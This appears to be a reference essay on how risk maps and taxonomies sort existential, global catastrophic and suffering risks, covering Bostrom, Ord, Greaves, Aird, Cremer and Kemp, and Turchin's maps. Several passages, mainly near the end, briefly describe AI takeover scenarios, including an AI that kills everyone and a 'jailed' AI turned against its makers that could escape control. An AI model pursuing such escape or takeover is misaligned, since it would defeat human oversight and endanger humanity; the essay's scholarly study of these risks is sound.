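# Maps and taxonomies of existential and suffering risks as a tool for prioritising research

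## What risk maps are and what they are for

A risk map is an organised overview of the ways humanity's future could go very badly. It can be a plain list, a table, a database or a diagram with arrows. Philosophers, disaster scholars and government analysts have made risk maps since the early 2000s, mostly to help decide which dangers deserve study. Each map sorts its entries using a taxonomy, or scheme of categories.

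A small research funder might have money for one programme and five candidates: pandemics, nuclear winter (the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun), a takeover by AI systems, permanent tyranny, and the suffering of artificial minds. These are different kinds of thing, which a simple list would hide. Nuclear winter is a mechanism by which a war could kill people far from the fighting, while pandemics are a class of events with several possible origins. Permanent tyranny is an end state, and an AI takeover is one way it might come about. The suffering of artificial minds could occur in a future that otherwise looks prosperous. Before the funder can compare the candidates, it has to know where they overlap and whether one piece of work would help with two of them. It should also ask whether a sixth candidate is missing.

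### Basic terms

A risk is the chance that a catastrophe will happen, as distinct from the catastrophe itself. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, credit the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord with making this distinction for the gravest cases. It matters to funders because their money can only lower the chance, and nobody will later be able to point to a catastrophe that was prevented.

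An existential risk is the chance of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case. The reference entry *Existential risk* on the discussion forum LessWrong also includes permanent global totalitarianism, and *Extinction of the human species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The term comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and scholars still dispute its exact scope.

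A global catastrophic risk is the chance of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not the damage is permanent. Sundaram and Mani record thresholds that range from ten million deaths to the death of a quarter of the world's population, with one tenth as the usual shorthand. Even the influenza pandemic of 1918 falls below one tenth, since the highest estimate is 100 million deaths, about 5.4 per cent of the people then alive. Researchers therefore have very few past cases to count, and none of human extinction.

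A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the chance of an event that causes suffering in cosmically significant amounts. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field (Beard and Torres, 2024), describes a hypothetical future in which humanity's descendants settle the universe and reach a stable state of advanced technology. This looks acceptable by Bostrom's standard, but if that universe holds far more suffering than well-being, an s-risk has occurred. With a map that covers only threats to humanity's potential, the funder could count such a future as a success and would miss the fifth candidate.

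A risk map sorts scenarios, each of which describes a path from a cause to a catastrophe. In one scenario, a volcanic super-eruption throws particles into the stratosphere, sunlight weakens, harvests fail and famine follows. Disaster researchers divide such a path into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the harmful event, here the eruption. The vulnerability is the weakness that lets the hazard do its damage, here the food system's dependence on normal sunlight. The exposure is the farmland and people under the dimmed sky. Beard and Torres describe work by Liu, Lauta and Maas, three scholars of disaster law and policy, who point out that even small hazards have brought down past civilisations that were already fragile.

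A risk factor is a condition that makes catastrophes more likely or worse without being one itself. Globaïa, a group that maintains an online map of existential risks, gives the example of fossil fuel depletion. People have already extracted the most accessible fossil fuels, so the survivors of a global collapse would find it harder to industrialise again.

### Forms of map

The simplest risk map is a list. In an assessment connected with the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the research organisation RAND (2024) covered six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Globaïa lists thirteen, partly because it counts natural and engineered pandemics separately, while RAND combines them. The lists also differ in what they cover. Globaïa mentions a global totalitarian state under bad governance,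 but RAND's list doesn't include permanent tyranny. Neither has an entry for the suffering of artificial minds. It is easy to check what a list covers, but lists rarely include the reason for their length, and Sundaram and Mani found the criteria behind the hazards named in the Act unclear.

A tree groups scenarios into branches, usually by origin. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, has one part on risks from nature, another on unintended consequences and a third on hostile acts. This arrangement shows which risks share an origin, but it separates scenarios that belong together for other purposes. A pandemic can start in wild animals, in a laboratory accident or in an attack, so it fits under all three branches, although hospitals would face much the same emergency in each case.

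A grid sorts scenarios by two properties, one on each axis. This makes empty cells visible, but a badly chosen axis leaves real cases with no cell. Bostrom's best-known grid sorts risks by severity and scope, with scope rising from personal through local and global to effects that last across generations. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks*, an article from a think tank on emerging technologies, objects that a survivable mutation in one person's germline affects one individual at first and then every later generation of that family. The grid has no cell for this case because its scope axis combines how many people a harm reaches with how long it lasts. A grid can also rank harms. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for placing mass suffering that stops short of extinction in a lesser class.

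Databases avoid the shortage of cells by giving each scenario a record with as many fields as the maker wants. The MIT AI Risk Repository is one example, limited to AI. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposed something similar for global catastrophes in general. Experts would write short summaries of the evidence in their own disciplines, and a group of editors would make the language consistent and keep the collection current. People can use such a database to answer many different questions, but it gives no overall picture until somebody chooses which fields to display, and its quality depends on how well it is maintained.

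In a network, the arrows matter more than the boxes. Globaïa traces a loop in which extreme heat cuts crop yields, food prices rise, fragile states break down and people flee. The strain on the receiving countries then weakens the international cooperation needed to limit the heat. A list or tree cannot show such a loop. But nearly everything connects to everything else, so a network has no natural boundary. It may also give funders the impression that every point is equally urgent.

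Within any of these forms, the choice of axis depends on the question, so a court and an engineer would reasonably want different taxonomies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys earlier taxonomies and finds that they differ widely even for AI alone. One sorts harms by accountability, with categories such as diffusion of responsibility and criminal weaponisation. Another sorts malicious uses by whether they threaten digital, physical or political security. A third sorts dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and whether the cause was internal or external.

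### What maps are supposed to do

The most ambitious use of risk maps is to find scenarios that nobody has thought of. Alexey Turchin, in *A map typology of human extinction risks*, turned a list of about 100 items into something like a periodic table for this purpose. His map is a weaker guide than the periodic table, because chemists could predict missing elements from a physical regularity, and no one has found a comparable regularity behind extinction risks. An empty cell may represent an overlooked danger or an impossible combination. Avin and colleagues admit that even an exhaustive search of their own scheme could still miss some risks. There are certainly risks left to find, though. Beard and Torres quote three researchers as saying that science had recognised supervolcanism only in the previous 25 years.

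Maps also help direct research by showing which experts a problem needs. Two pandemics may look alike in a list, but one that begins because a country neglected veterinary surveillance calls for experts in animal health, while one that begins with a laboratory accident calls for experts in how laboratories manage staff and incentives. Avin and colleagues want a map to serve as an index of the expertise each problem needs, which a government could consult when it has to assemble a team quickly.

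Risk maps can help researchers find measures that work against several risks, and this is the use with the best worked example. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars have unrelated causes, but each could reduce the sunlight that reaches crops. Avin and colleagues conclude that food production able to survive a winter of several years may deserve more attention than it would get from someone studying the three hazards separately. They caution that relevance to several risks is not enough to make a measure a higher priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk still matter. Maps can also classify remedies. One proposal on the Lifeboat Foundation's website sorts them by plan (prevent the catastrophe or survive it) and by the stages of carrying it out, on the ground that unstructured ideas make it hard to choose a plan or act in the right order. *Defence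 in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) matches each phase of a disaster to the layer of defence that could stop it at that phase.

Finally, a map can give different disciplines a shared vocabulary. If a volcanologist, a lawyer and an epidemiologist all separate the hazard from the vulnerability, they can at least tell whether they disagree. This has had doubtful success, since the field has not yet agreed on what counts as a global catastrophe.

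All four uses leave open what the funder is ranking. Prioritising action against a risk means asking where effort would remove the most harm with the means now available, while prioritising research means asking where new knowledge would most improve later decisions. The two rankings can differ sharply. In October 2026, according to Globaïa, a Lancet Commission on threats to health ranked dangers by preventable harm, the difference between the harm expected in a plausible worst case and in a plausible best case. Supervolcanoes scored zero because no known measure could stop an eruption. That score may be defensible as a guide to action, but it would be a mistake to use it to guide research, because it reflects present knowledge, which research aims to change. Even for action the zero looks too low, since the Commission credits resilient food sources with making a nuclear famine less severe,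 and the same foods would feed people after a supervolcanic eruption.

The suffering of artificial minds is the opposite case. A funder that does not know whether such minds could suffer has little basis for action yet, but it may have a lot to learn.

### How the field came about

The idea that humanity could go extinct is recent. Most naturalists denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that certain fossil bones belonged to extinct mammoths and mastodons. Beard and Torres note that, until the second half of the twentieth century, the only cause of human extinction scientists agreed on was the slow running-down of the universe. Nuclear weapons changed this. The scientists who warned of the danger usually traced a single chain from a hazard to its effects, for instance from nuclear war to firestorms, soot and famine. Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979)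 was the first non-fiction book about how humanity could end.

Beard and Torres divide what came next into three waves, the first beginning with Bostrom's 2002 paper. (Sundaram and Mani summarise the same scheme but put Bostrom in the second wave.) Bostrom treated all the dangers as one class and sorted them by outcome into four groups. He drew on a version of utilitarianism that favours the largest possible total of well-being, and on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to pass beyond their biological limits. This is why he could count permanent stagnation as a disaster alongside extinction. In practice, however, first-wave researchers continued to sort risks by cause. Beard and Torres object that this works only if few paths lead to a catastrophe and simple models can capture them.

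The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 around the question of how to do the most good with limited resources. It brought money, new institutes and the habit of calculating expected value by multiplying probability by value. Bostrom calculated that if there were even a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10<sup>54</sup> years of life, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth many times as much as saving a billion lives. Critics see this result as a sign that the method is flawed. Using expected value also made room for s-risks, because a future can have negative value as well as no value.

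Researchers of the third wave, many of them from disaster studies and the environmental sciences, look at how global systems fail. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complained that researchers in the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity. Avin and colleagues' framework, which sorts scenarios by the systems they damage, how they spread and which defences fail, belongs to this wave. Beard and Torres also belong to it, which should be borne in mind when they criticise the other two waves. They grant that many scholars have moved between waves without noticing any break. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) report that the field has grown considerably over two decades but has itself been little studied. The field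 also remains geographically narrow, which affects every map it produces. In a rough count of the academic literature up to 2024, Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 per cent of publications and authors in Africa for 1.1 per cent.

### The order of work

The first step in making a risk map is to decide which outcomes count, since a map of extinction alone would leave out two of the funder's five candidates. The mapmaker then collects scenarios and chooses the axes. Cause, spread and failed defences suit most catastrophes, but suffering risks need some axes of their own. The map also needs a rule for scenarios that fit two categories, or the funder will count them twice. Estimates of likelihood and severity make sense only once the categories are definite, and research priorities depend on those estimates. The last step is to test the map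 and keep it up to date, and a failed test can mean revising any of the earlier choices.

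## Deciding which outcomes count

Deciding which outcomes to include on a map requires a value judgement, because a risk is the chance of something bad. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that nobody can tell how serious a risk is, or whether it is a risk at all, without a standard for comparing outcomes. For simplicity, he assumes that a person's life usually has positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. A funder that accepts these assumptions will treat extinction as an enormous loss, since it prevents every later life. A funder that cares mostly about people now alive, or mostly about suffering, will want other outcomes on its map.

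### Bostrom's first classes

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) used an earlier, simpler version of his grid. It had six cells, with scope divided into personal, local and global, and intensity into endurable and terminal. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. An outcome is terminal if it kills its victims or irreversibly takes away most of their chance to live as they would wish, so a life sentence in prison is terminal for the prisoner. Because permanence matters more than cruelty in this grid, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as an endurable global risk. Humanity could eventually recover from it, though he added that it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. *Endgame Philosophy* objects to this kind of ranking.

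Bostrom then sorted existential risks into four classes, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth. Nuclear war and an engineered virus are examples. In a crunch, human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman, which he defines as a society of beings with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. A crunch could follow if civilisation collapsed after using up the coal and ores that are easiest to mine, or if a fundamentalist world government stopped the development of new technology.

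In a shriek, a posthuman society comes about but realises only a very narrow range of what is possible and desirable. One example is an uploaded mind (a person's mind transferred to a computer) that improves itself, takes power and shapes the world to its own taste. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value. This could happen if artificial minds that spent resources on play or other unproductive activities lost out to competitors that did not.

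Because these classes describe outcomes, they separate scenarios with the same cause. A world government that blocks the way to posthumanity is a crunch, while a repressive government of a posthuman world is a shriek. A badly programmed superintelligence is listed under both bangs and shrieks. A funder with a programme on tyranny would therefore have to look under both crunches and shrieks. But the scheme includes disasters in which nobody dies, which a list of hazards can easily omit.

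Bostrom admitted that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. If a desirable future has to include many of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to a flourishing posthuman world eighty years from now would be a shriek, since almost everyone now living would have died first. Bangs depend on a value judgement too, namely that being alive is not worse than not existing. If it were better not to exist, he wrote, then a collective decision to die out should not count as an existential disaster.

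### What changed in 2013

In the later paper, Bostrom renamed the classes and redrew their boundaries. Human extinction means that humanity ends before reaching technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", and in subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects that later events destroy. He presented this as an improved classification without explaining every change, but most of the reasons are fairly clear from the text.

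The largest change is in the test, which was whether humanity became posthuman in 2002 and whether it reached technological maturity in 2013. Technological maturity is the point at which economic productivity and control over nature come close to the maximum that is feasible. It describes what a civilisation can do and leaves open what kind of beings live in it. Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation now rest on purely descriptive criteria, whereas the other two classes still require a value judgement. People who disagree about the good life can therefore agree on what belongs in the first two classes. Choosing this test is still a value judgement, which Bostrom defends on the ground that mature technology could produce outcomes of great value, such as astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

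He also reversed his position on harmless extinction. He now counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even though certain cases would be relatively benign under some theories of value. The term therefore no longer implies that the event is bad all things considered. Researchers can list extinction on a map without first settling whether it is bad, but an outcome's presence on the map is not in itself a reason to prevent it.

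In 2013, Bostrom dropped the word "sudden" from his definition of extinction. His 2002 scheme had no proper place for a slow decline in fertility that ended the species, since this would be too gradual for a "bang" and, unlike a "crunch", would not leave human life continuing. Under the 2013 definition, only the timing of extinction matters. If humanity dies out in the far future because the universe has run down, after realising a good part of its potential, Bostrom counts that as a success.

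Permanent stagnation has three subclasses: unrecovered collapse, plateauing (progress levels off far below maturity) and recurrent collapse. Bostrom considers recurrent collapse hard to sustain, because its cause must be strong enough to topple civilisation every time, too weak to kill everyone, and able to strike again even though each civilisation tries to learn from the last. Flawed realisation has two subclasses. In an unconsummated realisation, a civilisation has mature technology but never puts it to good use, as with a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness. An ephemeral realisation starts well but is bound to decay. Bostrom separates this from subsequent ruination, in which something else, perhaps hostile aliens, ruins a sound start. He does so because people today may influence whether the start is sound but can do nothing about what happens afterwards.

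Bostrom's 2013 severity axis ends at "crushing", which covers both death and a permanent, drastic loss in quality of life. In a note, he observes that some theories of value recognise states much worse than death and that the axis could be extended to a "hellish" level, but he does not develop the idea. A world without people and a world full of permanent torture can therefore occupy the same point on his grid, which is of little help to a funder that wants to compare them.

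### Ord's three classes

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by which features of the future become fixed. His classes are extinction; unrecoverable collapse, in which humanity survives without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays permanently in a terrible form with little or no value. He does not use technological maturity as a formal test. The three schemes overlap considerably but do not match exactly.

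| Outcome | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden disaster kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Civilisation collapses and never returns | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Technology stops for good near today's level, but people live well | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | No obvious class |
| A tyranny with mature technology lasts for good | Shriek | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
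| A good, technologically mature civilisation slowly decays | Whimper | Flawed realisation if the decay was inevitable from the start, otherwise subsequent ruination | Depends on what is left |

The schemes differ most on the third row, the comfortable plateau. Both of Bostrom's schemes give it a definite place among existential catastrophes. Ord's scheme would have to either leave it out or count it as a dystopia, a term that poorly describes a society whose members live well.

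All three schemes depend on permanence, which nobody can observe when a catastrophe begins. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares two ways of dealing with this. The first defines an existential catastrophe as an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. People living under a new world dictatorship could then never be certain that they had suffered one, because the dictatorship might still fall. Oddly, the definition would also count helping someone across a road as an existential catastrophe if the help led, through an unforeseeable chain of accidents, to permanent tyranny a century later.

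The second definition is based on the loss of expected value. Suppose a dictatorship has a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever, that a future under it would be worth nothing, and that its fall would restore humanity's earlier prospects. The dictatorship destroys 90 per cent of the future's expected value on the day it takes power, so it counts as a catastrophe from that day even if it falls ten years later. This definition suits a risk map better because mapmakers have to classify scenarios before they happen, but it requires them to estimate how likely recovery is. Bostrom similarly argues that anyone who calls a collapse permanent should explain why people would not rebuild.

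### When a catastrophe is global

The threshold for a global catastrophe is lower. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* website, which presents Bostrom and Ćirković's book, counts an event with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed, but not one with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage. The editors saw no need for a precise cut-off between the two.

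That leaves a thousandfold gap, so it is unclear whether a famine that killed a million people would count. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, took the upper figures as the threshold and described global catastrophes as events that cause at least roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage. By that threshold, the famine would not count. The vagueness matters little when discussing extreme futures, but anyone who counts past catastrophes to estimate their frequency needs to choose a threshold and state it.

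A more serious limitation is that the thresholds measure only deaths and money. Under Bostrom and Ćirković's thresholds, some existential risks are not global catastrophic risks, although Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, repeat the field's common view that all of them are. Aird (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, gives the counterexample of what Ord calls a desired dystopia, a world in which a large share of the inhabitants favour the state of affairs that has ruined their prospects. Ord's examples include a world that never recognises some grave injustice, a world fixed in a single fundamentalist religion, and a humanity that deliberately replaces itself with machines incapable of feeling, without realising how much less valuable they are. Such a change could happen without a spike in deaths or a fall in output, and possibly without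 anyone living through it noticing that anything had gone wrong.

Aird mentions another definition, by Yassif, which covers anything that could permanently alter the course of civilisation in a way that undermines its long-term potential. Desired dystopias would count as global catastrophes under this definition. But it lacks the main advantage of the old definition, which could be applied by counting.

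### Where suffering risks fit

Aird drew three diagrams to clear up these confusions. The first divides existential catastrophe into extinction and "failed continuation", which covers every case where humanity survives but loses its potential. The second adds a circle for global catastrophes. This circle includes all extinctions, most or all unrecoverable collapses, and only some dystopias. It also includes many disasters from which humanity would recover. The third shows existential, global and suffering catastrophes as three partly overlapping circles. "Suffering catastrophe" is Aird's own term for the event itself. The sizes of the areas do not represent how likely the events are.

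Many scenarios are both existential risks and suffering risks. A stable world tyranny could keep billions of people in each generation in slavery-like conditions. An AI system might kill everyone and then run vast numbers of detailed simulations whose inhabitants can feel. A dystopia whose members are content might spread wild animals to other planets, or create digital minds, without ever noticing that those animals or minds suffer.

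Suffering risks are not a subset of existential risks either. In an example that Aird takes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that focuses on suffering risks, three quarters of the universe is full of happiness and one quarter is full of suffering. The suffering is astronomical, but someone who thinks the happiness outweighs it could regard this universe as fulfilling humanity's potential. For that person, it would be a suffering catastrophe but not an existential catastrophe.

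The second argument depends on what one means by potential. Baumann (2017) describes a view on which a future in space is valuable only if it contains no severe suffering. On that view, any suffering catastrophe destroys humanity's potential, so suffering risks are a subset of existential risks. Aird concedes that his third diagram may be inaccurate for people with such values. The diagram is a good picture of how the terms relate on common moral views, but that relationship depends on the moral view as well as the scenarios.

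The definition of a suffering risk has changed. In 2017 Max Daniel, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, defined it as a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far greater than all the suffering there has been on Earth. The Center's newer definition refers to suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering rather than past suffering.

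Lukas Gloor, a former member of the Center, gave two reasons for changing the definition in a comment on Aird's post. The first was that the old definition covered futures that hardly anyone wants to prevent. In a utopia that filled a galaxy, occasional headaches among enough people could add up to more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Calling that utopia a suffering risk seemed to imply that it should not come about, and the Center had received many complaints that this was off-putting. The second reason was that if the term covers things that even people strongly focused on suffering would not work on, others may conclude that suffering risks in general don't matter. Under the new definition, a suffering risk is unlikely to be negligible on most longtermist views.

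Both reasons are good, but the new definition is harder to apply because it depends on a forecast of future suffering. Suppose one forecaster expects the future to contain 1,000 units of suffering and another expects 10. An event that would add 5 units is half a per cent of the first forecaster's total and half of the second's, so only the second would class it as a suffering risk. The forecast must also cover the scenarios that the mapmaker is trying to classify. In practice, an order-of-magnitude estimate may be enough, provided that the mapmaker writes it down.

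### Five scenarios under two views

The table below shows how values affect a map by applying the same definitions under two different views. An ordinary longtermist here holds that most of what matters lies in the far future and that enough happiness can outweigh suffering. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view holds that happiness cannot easily make up for severe suffering, so humanity fulfils its potential only if almost no suffering remains. The second column uses the thresholds of deaths and damage.

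| Scenario | Global catastrophe? | Ordinary longtermist | Strongly suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies painlessly | Yes | Existential catastrophe, and among the worst outcomes | Existential by Bostrom's 2013 definition, but perhaps not bad |
| A pandemic kills 10 million people and the world recovers | Yes, at the threshold | Neither existential nor a suffering catastrophe | The same |
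| A cruel global tyranny lasts for good | Not necessarily | Existential, and a suffering catastrophe if the scale is large enough | The same |
| A dystopia lasts for good and its inhabitants like it | No | Existential if most of the future's value is lost | Depends on whether any beings in it suffer |
| The universe is three quarters happy and one quarter suffering | No | A suffering catastrophe but not an existential one | Both |

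The answers are the same under both views only for the pandemic and the tyranny. Painless extinction has the same label in both columns because Bostrom made extinction a descriptive class, but the funder can no longer use the label to decide whether to spend money on that risk. Greaves notes that views that strongly prioritise reducing suffering are less likely to support the conclusion that premature extinction would be bad.

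The dystopia that people like covers two different scenarios. If humanity replaces itself with unfeeling machines, a typical longtermist will think nearly everything of value has been lost, while someone focused on suffering may see little to regret. If contented citizens keep vast numbers of digital minds in misery, both will call it a catastrophe, and the suffering-focused person may consider it the worst outcome in the table. Labelling both scenarios "dystopia" hides how much suffering each contains, which is the one fact that person's judgement depends on.

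If happiness and suffering of equal intensity cancel out, the mixed universe has a net value of 3/4 − 1/4, or half that of a wholly happy universe. Bostrom calls a future "dismally" flawed when it realises only a small part of the possible value, so a future that realises half of it would not qualify. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness, the net value is 3/4 − *w*/4, which is negative when *w* is greater than 3. The same scenario can therefore be an acceptable future or one worse than nothing, depending on the weight given to suffering.

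### Whose idea of potential

In a critique first circulated as a preprint in 2021, Cremer and Kemp argue that defining existential risk by lost potential or lost value brings the ethics of a small group into what should be a study of risk on behalf of everyone. They call this outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism and total utilitarianism, the two views behind Bostrom's 2002 paper, with strong longtermism (the view that in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the far future). Their strongest example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction through nuclear war.

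The example fairly represents what Bostrom wrote. He says that the other classes are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, though he doesn't claim that all existential catastrophes are equally bad. In 2002 he even listed the technology simply proving too difficult as a crunch.

Cremer and Kemp have weaker evidence that few people share the outlook. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories to which total utilitarianism belongs. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association with 760 responses, 90 per cent from men. The second survey covers only people who joined an association, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist premises. They also grant that an unpopular view can be correct, but they object that a field which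 speaks for humanity takes a risk by relying on a single view of this kind.

Ord's definition looks more neutral. He defines humanity's potential as all the futures that remain open to it, and he leaves the choice among them to a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion held once humanity has made itself safe. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot know which risks threaten their potential until they have some idea of what that potential is. Some choices must also be made before then, such as whether to slow technological progress, which one person may see as safer and a transhumanist may see as a danger in itself. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because readers can see its commitments and correct for them. They add that none of the definitions specifies how much potential humanity must lose, or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, before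 a risk counts as existential.

Bostrom's 2013 paper already gave part of an answer, arguing that people who reject utilitarianism have their own reasons to avoid existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams holds that people owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. Others may feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. And since everyone may be mistaken about what is valuable, there is a case for keeping options open. These are strong reasons to avoid extinction and fairly strong reasons to avoid permanent tyranny, but weaker reasons to avoid the plateau. A fair society that lasted a billion years would seem to carry on Adams's project, and it would lose options only if its members could never decide to do something else.

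Greaves offers a better reply, although she does not address Cremer and Kemp. She points out that a definition limited to extinction leaves out cases that analysts worry about at least as much. A nuclear war might permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence, a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world, and extreme climate change might permanently shrink the population that the Earth can support. The wider concept is also useful to people who do not share Bostrom's ethics. Some people do not regard premature extinction as a great evil, because they give priority to suffering or think humans do too much harm to other species. Greaves argues that even they are likely to need a word for disasters on this scale, and to agree that a permanent totalitarian takeover is one.

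This is a strong defence of having a broader category, but it doesn't settle what belongs there. Greaves builds her own definitions by taking premature extinction as the benchmark and including whatever is about as bad or worse. She concedes that this method picks out very bad events only if extinction is very bad, and she leaves open what benchmark people who disagree should use. Her definitions therefore don't resolve the dispute over the billion-year plateau.

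Cremer and Kemp would divide the field into four parts. Two would be philosophical, covering the ethics of extinction and the ethics of different forms of society. The other two would be scientific, studying what contributes to global catastrophes and to human extinction. They would still consider dystopias, and suggest beginning with those that most theories of value would reject, which brings them closer to Greaves than their criticism of the field might suggest. But the scientific half would still depend on values, because someone has to decide what to count. A count of human deaths would leave out the suffering of artificial minds, so the funder's fifth candidate would be left off the map before anyone had argued about it.

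A more modest part of their proposal, which is easier to put into practice, asks researchers to separate risks that look threatening on many sets of values from those that do so only on one notion of potential. A mapmaker can do this by recording, for each outcome, the views on which it counts as a catastrophe. Cruel and permanent tyranny would count on almost all of them. The plateau could stay on the map with a note that it is a catastrophe only for those who think humanity's potential requires much more advanced technology.

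## Collecting scenarios

Once the outcomes are settled, there are three common ways to collect scenarios to sort: one author writes a list, a team gathers lists that others have published, or a group of experts proposes scenarios and scores them. A scenario left out at this step cannot be considered later, when funding is allocated.

### One author's list

Turchin's 2015 map of extinction risks grew out of a chance conversation. In 2008 he showed a book he was writing about global catastrophe to a family friend, a geologist, who said his own institute had designed a nuclear-powered machine that could melt its way deep into the Earth. Turchin thought such a machine could become a doomsday weapon, but he was most surprised by how easily he had learned of it. If a friend who didn't study catastrophic risks knew of a way to destroy humanity, and had not fully recognised it as one, then scientists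 in other disciplines might know of many more.

His list of about 100 items included some that he did not consider really dangerous. He arranged them by the basic mechanism of the disaster and the historical epoch in which it could happen. To place dangers in future epochs, he chose Ray Kurzweil's forecast, in which technology grows exponentially and produces extremely powerful inventions by the middle of this century. He also graded each item as a main, possible or hypothetical risk.

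This way of filling a map takes the least work, since one person can do it alone and keep the level of detail consistent. But the forecast affects every column. A mapmaker who expected technology to slow down would move many high-technology items into a later epoch, and would probably look harder for gradual dangers such as soil erosion. Turchin (2018) says openly in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* that he writes as a transhumanist who expects nanotechnology, biotechnology and strong AI to mature this century. Cremer and Kemp ask for this openness, but they also want the field to draw on a wider range of assumptions, which no single author can supply.

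Readers found several faults in the map. One pointed out that it mixed human extinction with the collapse of civilisation, since items such as resource depletion could cause only a collapse. The reader also objected that fascism was not an existential risk, that one box described a desirable future, and that voluntary extinction was missing. Turchin replied that he intended the map to cover only extinction, but that collapse and dangerous ideologies make extinction more likely. He proposed putting all such items on a separate line at the bottom for "second level risks", which are much the same as risk factors.

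The extra line works well for resource depletion but not for the desirable future, which doesn't belong on a risk map at all. Fascism is at most a risk factor on a map of extinction, but a permanent fascist world government belongs on a map that includes lasting dystopia. An author working alone can easily let the scope drift in this way, because nobody else checks whether each item belongs.

Another reader thought some of the examples were redundant or contrived, and asked where the probabilities for 2030 and 2050 came from. Turchin answered that the figures were "more or less arbitrary". He wanted them to show that the risks were high and growing, and to reach a total of around 50 per cent, in line with other authors' estimates. He had therefore set the trend and the total before the individual figures, so a funder should not use those figures to choose between items.

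### Whether an empty cell predicts a new risk

Turchin hoped that the gaps in a table would point to new risks, and a later classification offers a way to test this. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts AI catastrophes on a grid. It covers only human extinction and the end of civilisation, and excludes suffering risks.

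The rows of the grid give the AI's level of power, in eight steps from today's narrow systems, which are good at one kind of task, to an AI that spreads across the galaxy. The ten columns show whose agency leads to the catastrophe, and include human error, human terror, bugs in the AI, and conflict among several agents. Turchin and Denkenberger chose these axes because an AI's power roughly indicates how much time people have to prepare, and the source of agency shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

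Roughly two thirds of the 80 cells are empty, for different reasons. Some combinations are contradictory. For example, one column is for catastrophes that happen because AI does not exist, which cannot apply to a galactic AI. Other cells are empty only because of how Turchin and Denkenberger classified a scenario. They describe a bug that the first programmers left in the code and that shows up only at a very late stage, but they class it as one of the AI's technical faults, so the cell for human error and an AI that rules the Earth is empty.

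A few of the empty cells correspond to plausible scenarios. One row is for a "jailed" AI, which has turned against its makers but has not yet escaped their control. Its cell for human error is blank, although an operator could let the AI out by mistake. This scenario is reasonable to add, but anyone who thought briefly about the row would come up with it. The grid does not distinguish this cell from the empty cells whose combinations are contradictory, so a person still has to judge each one.

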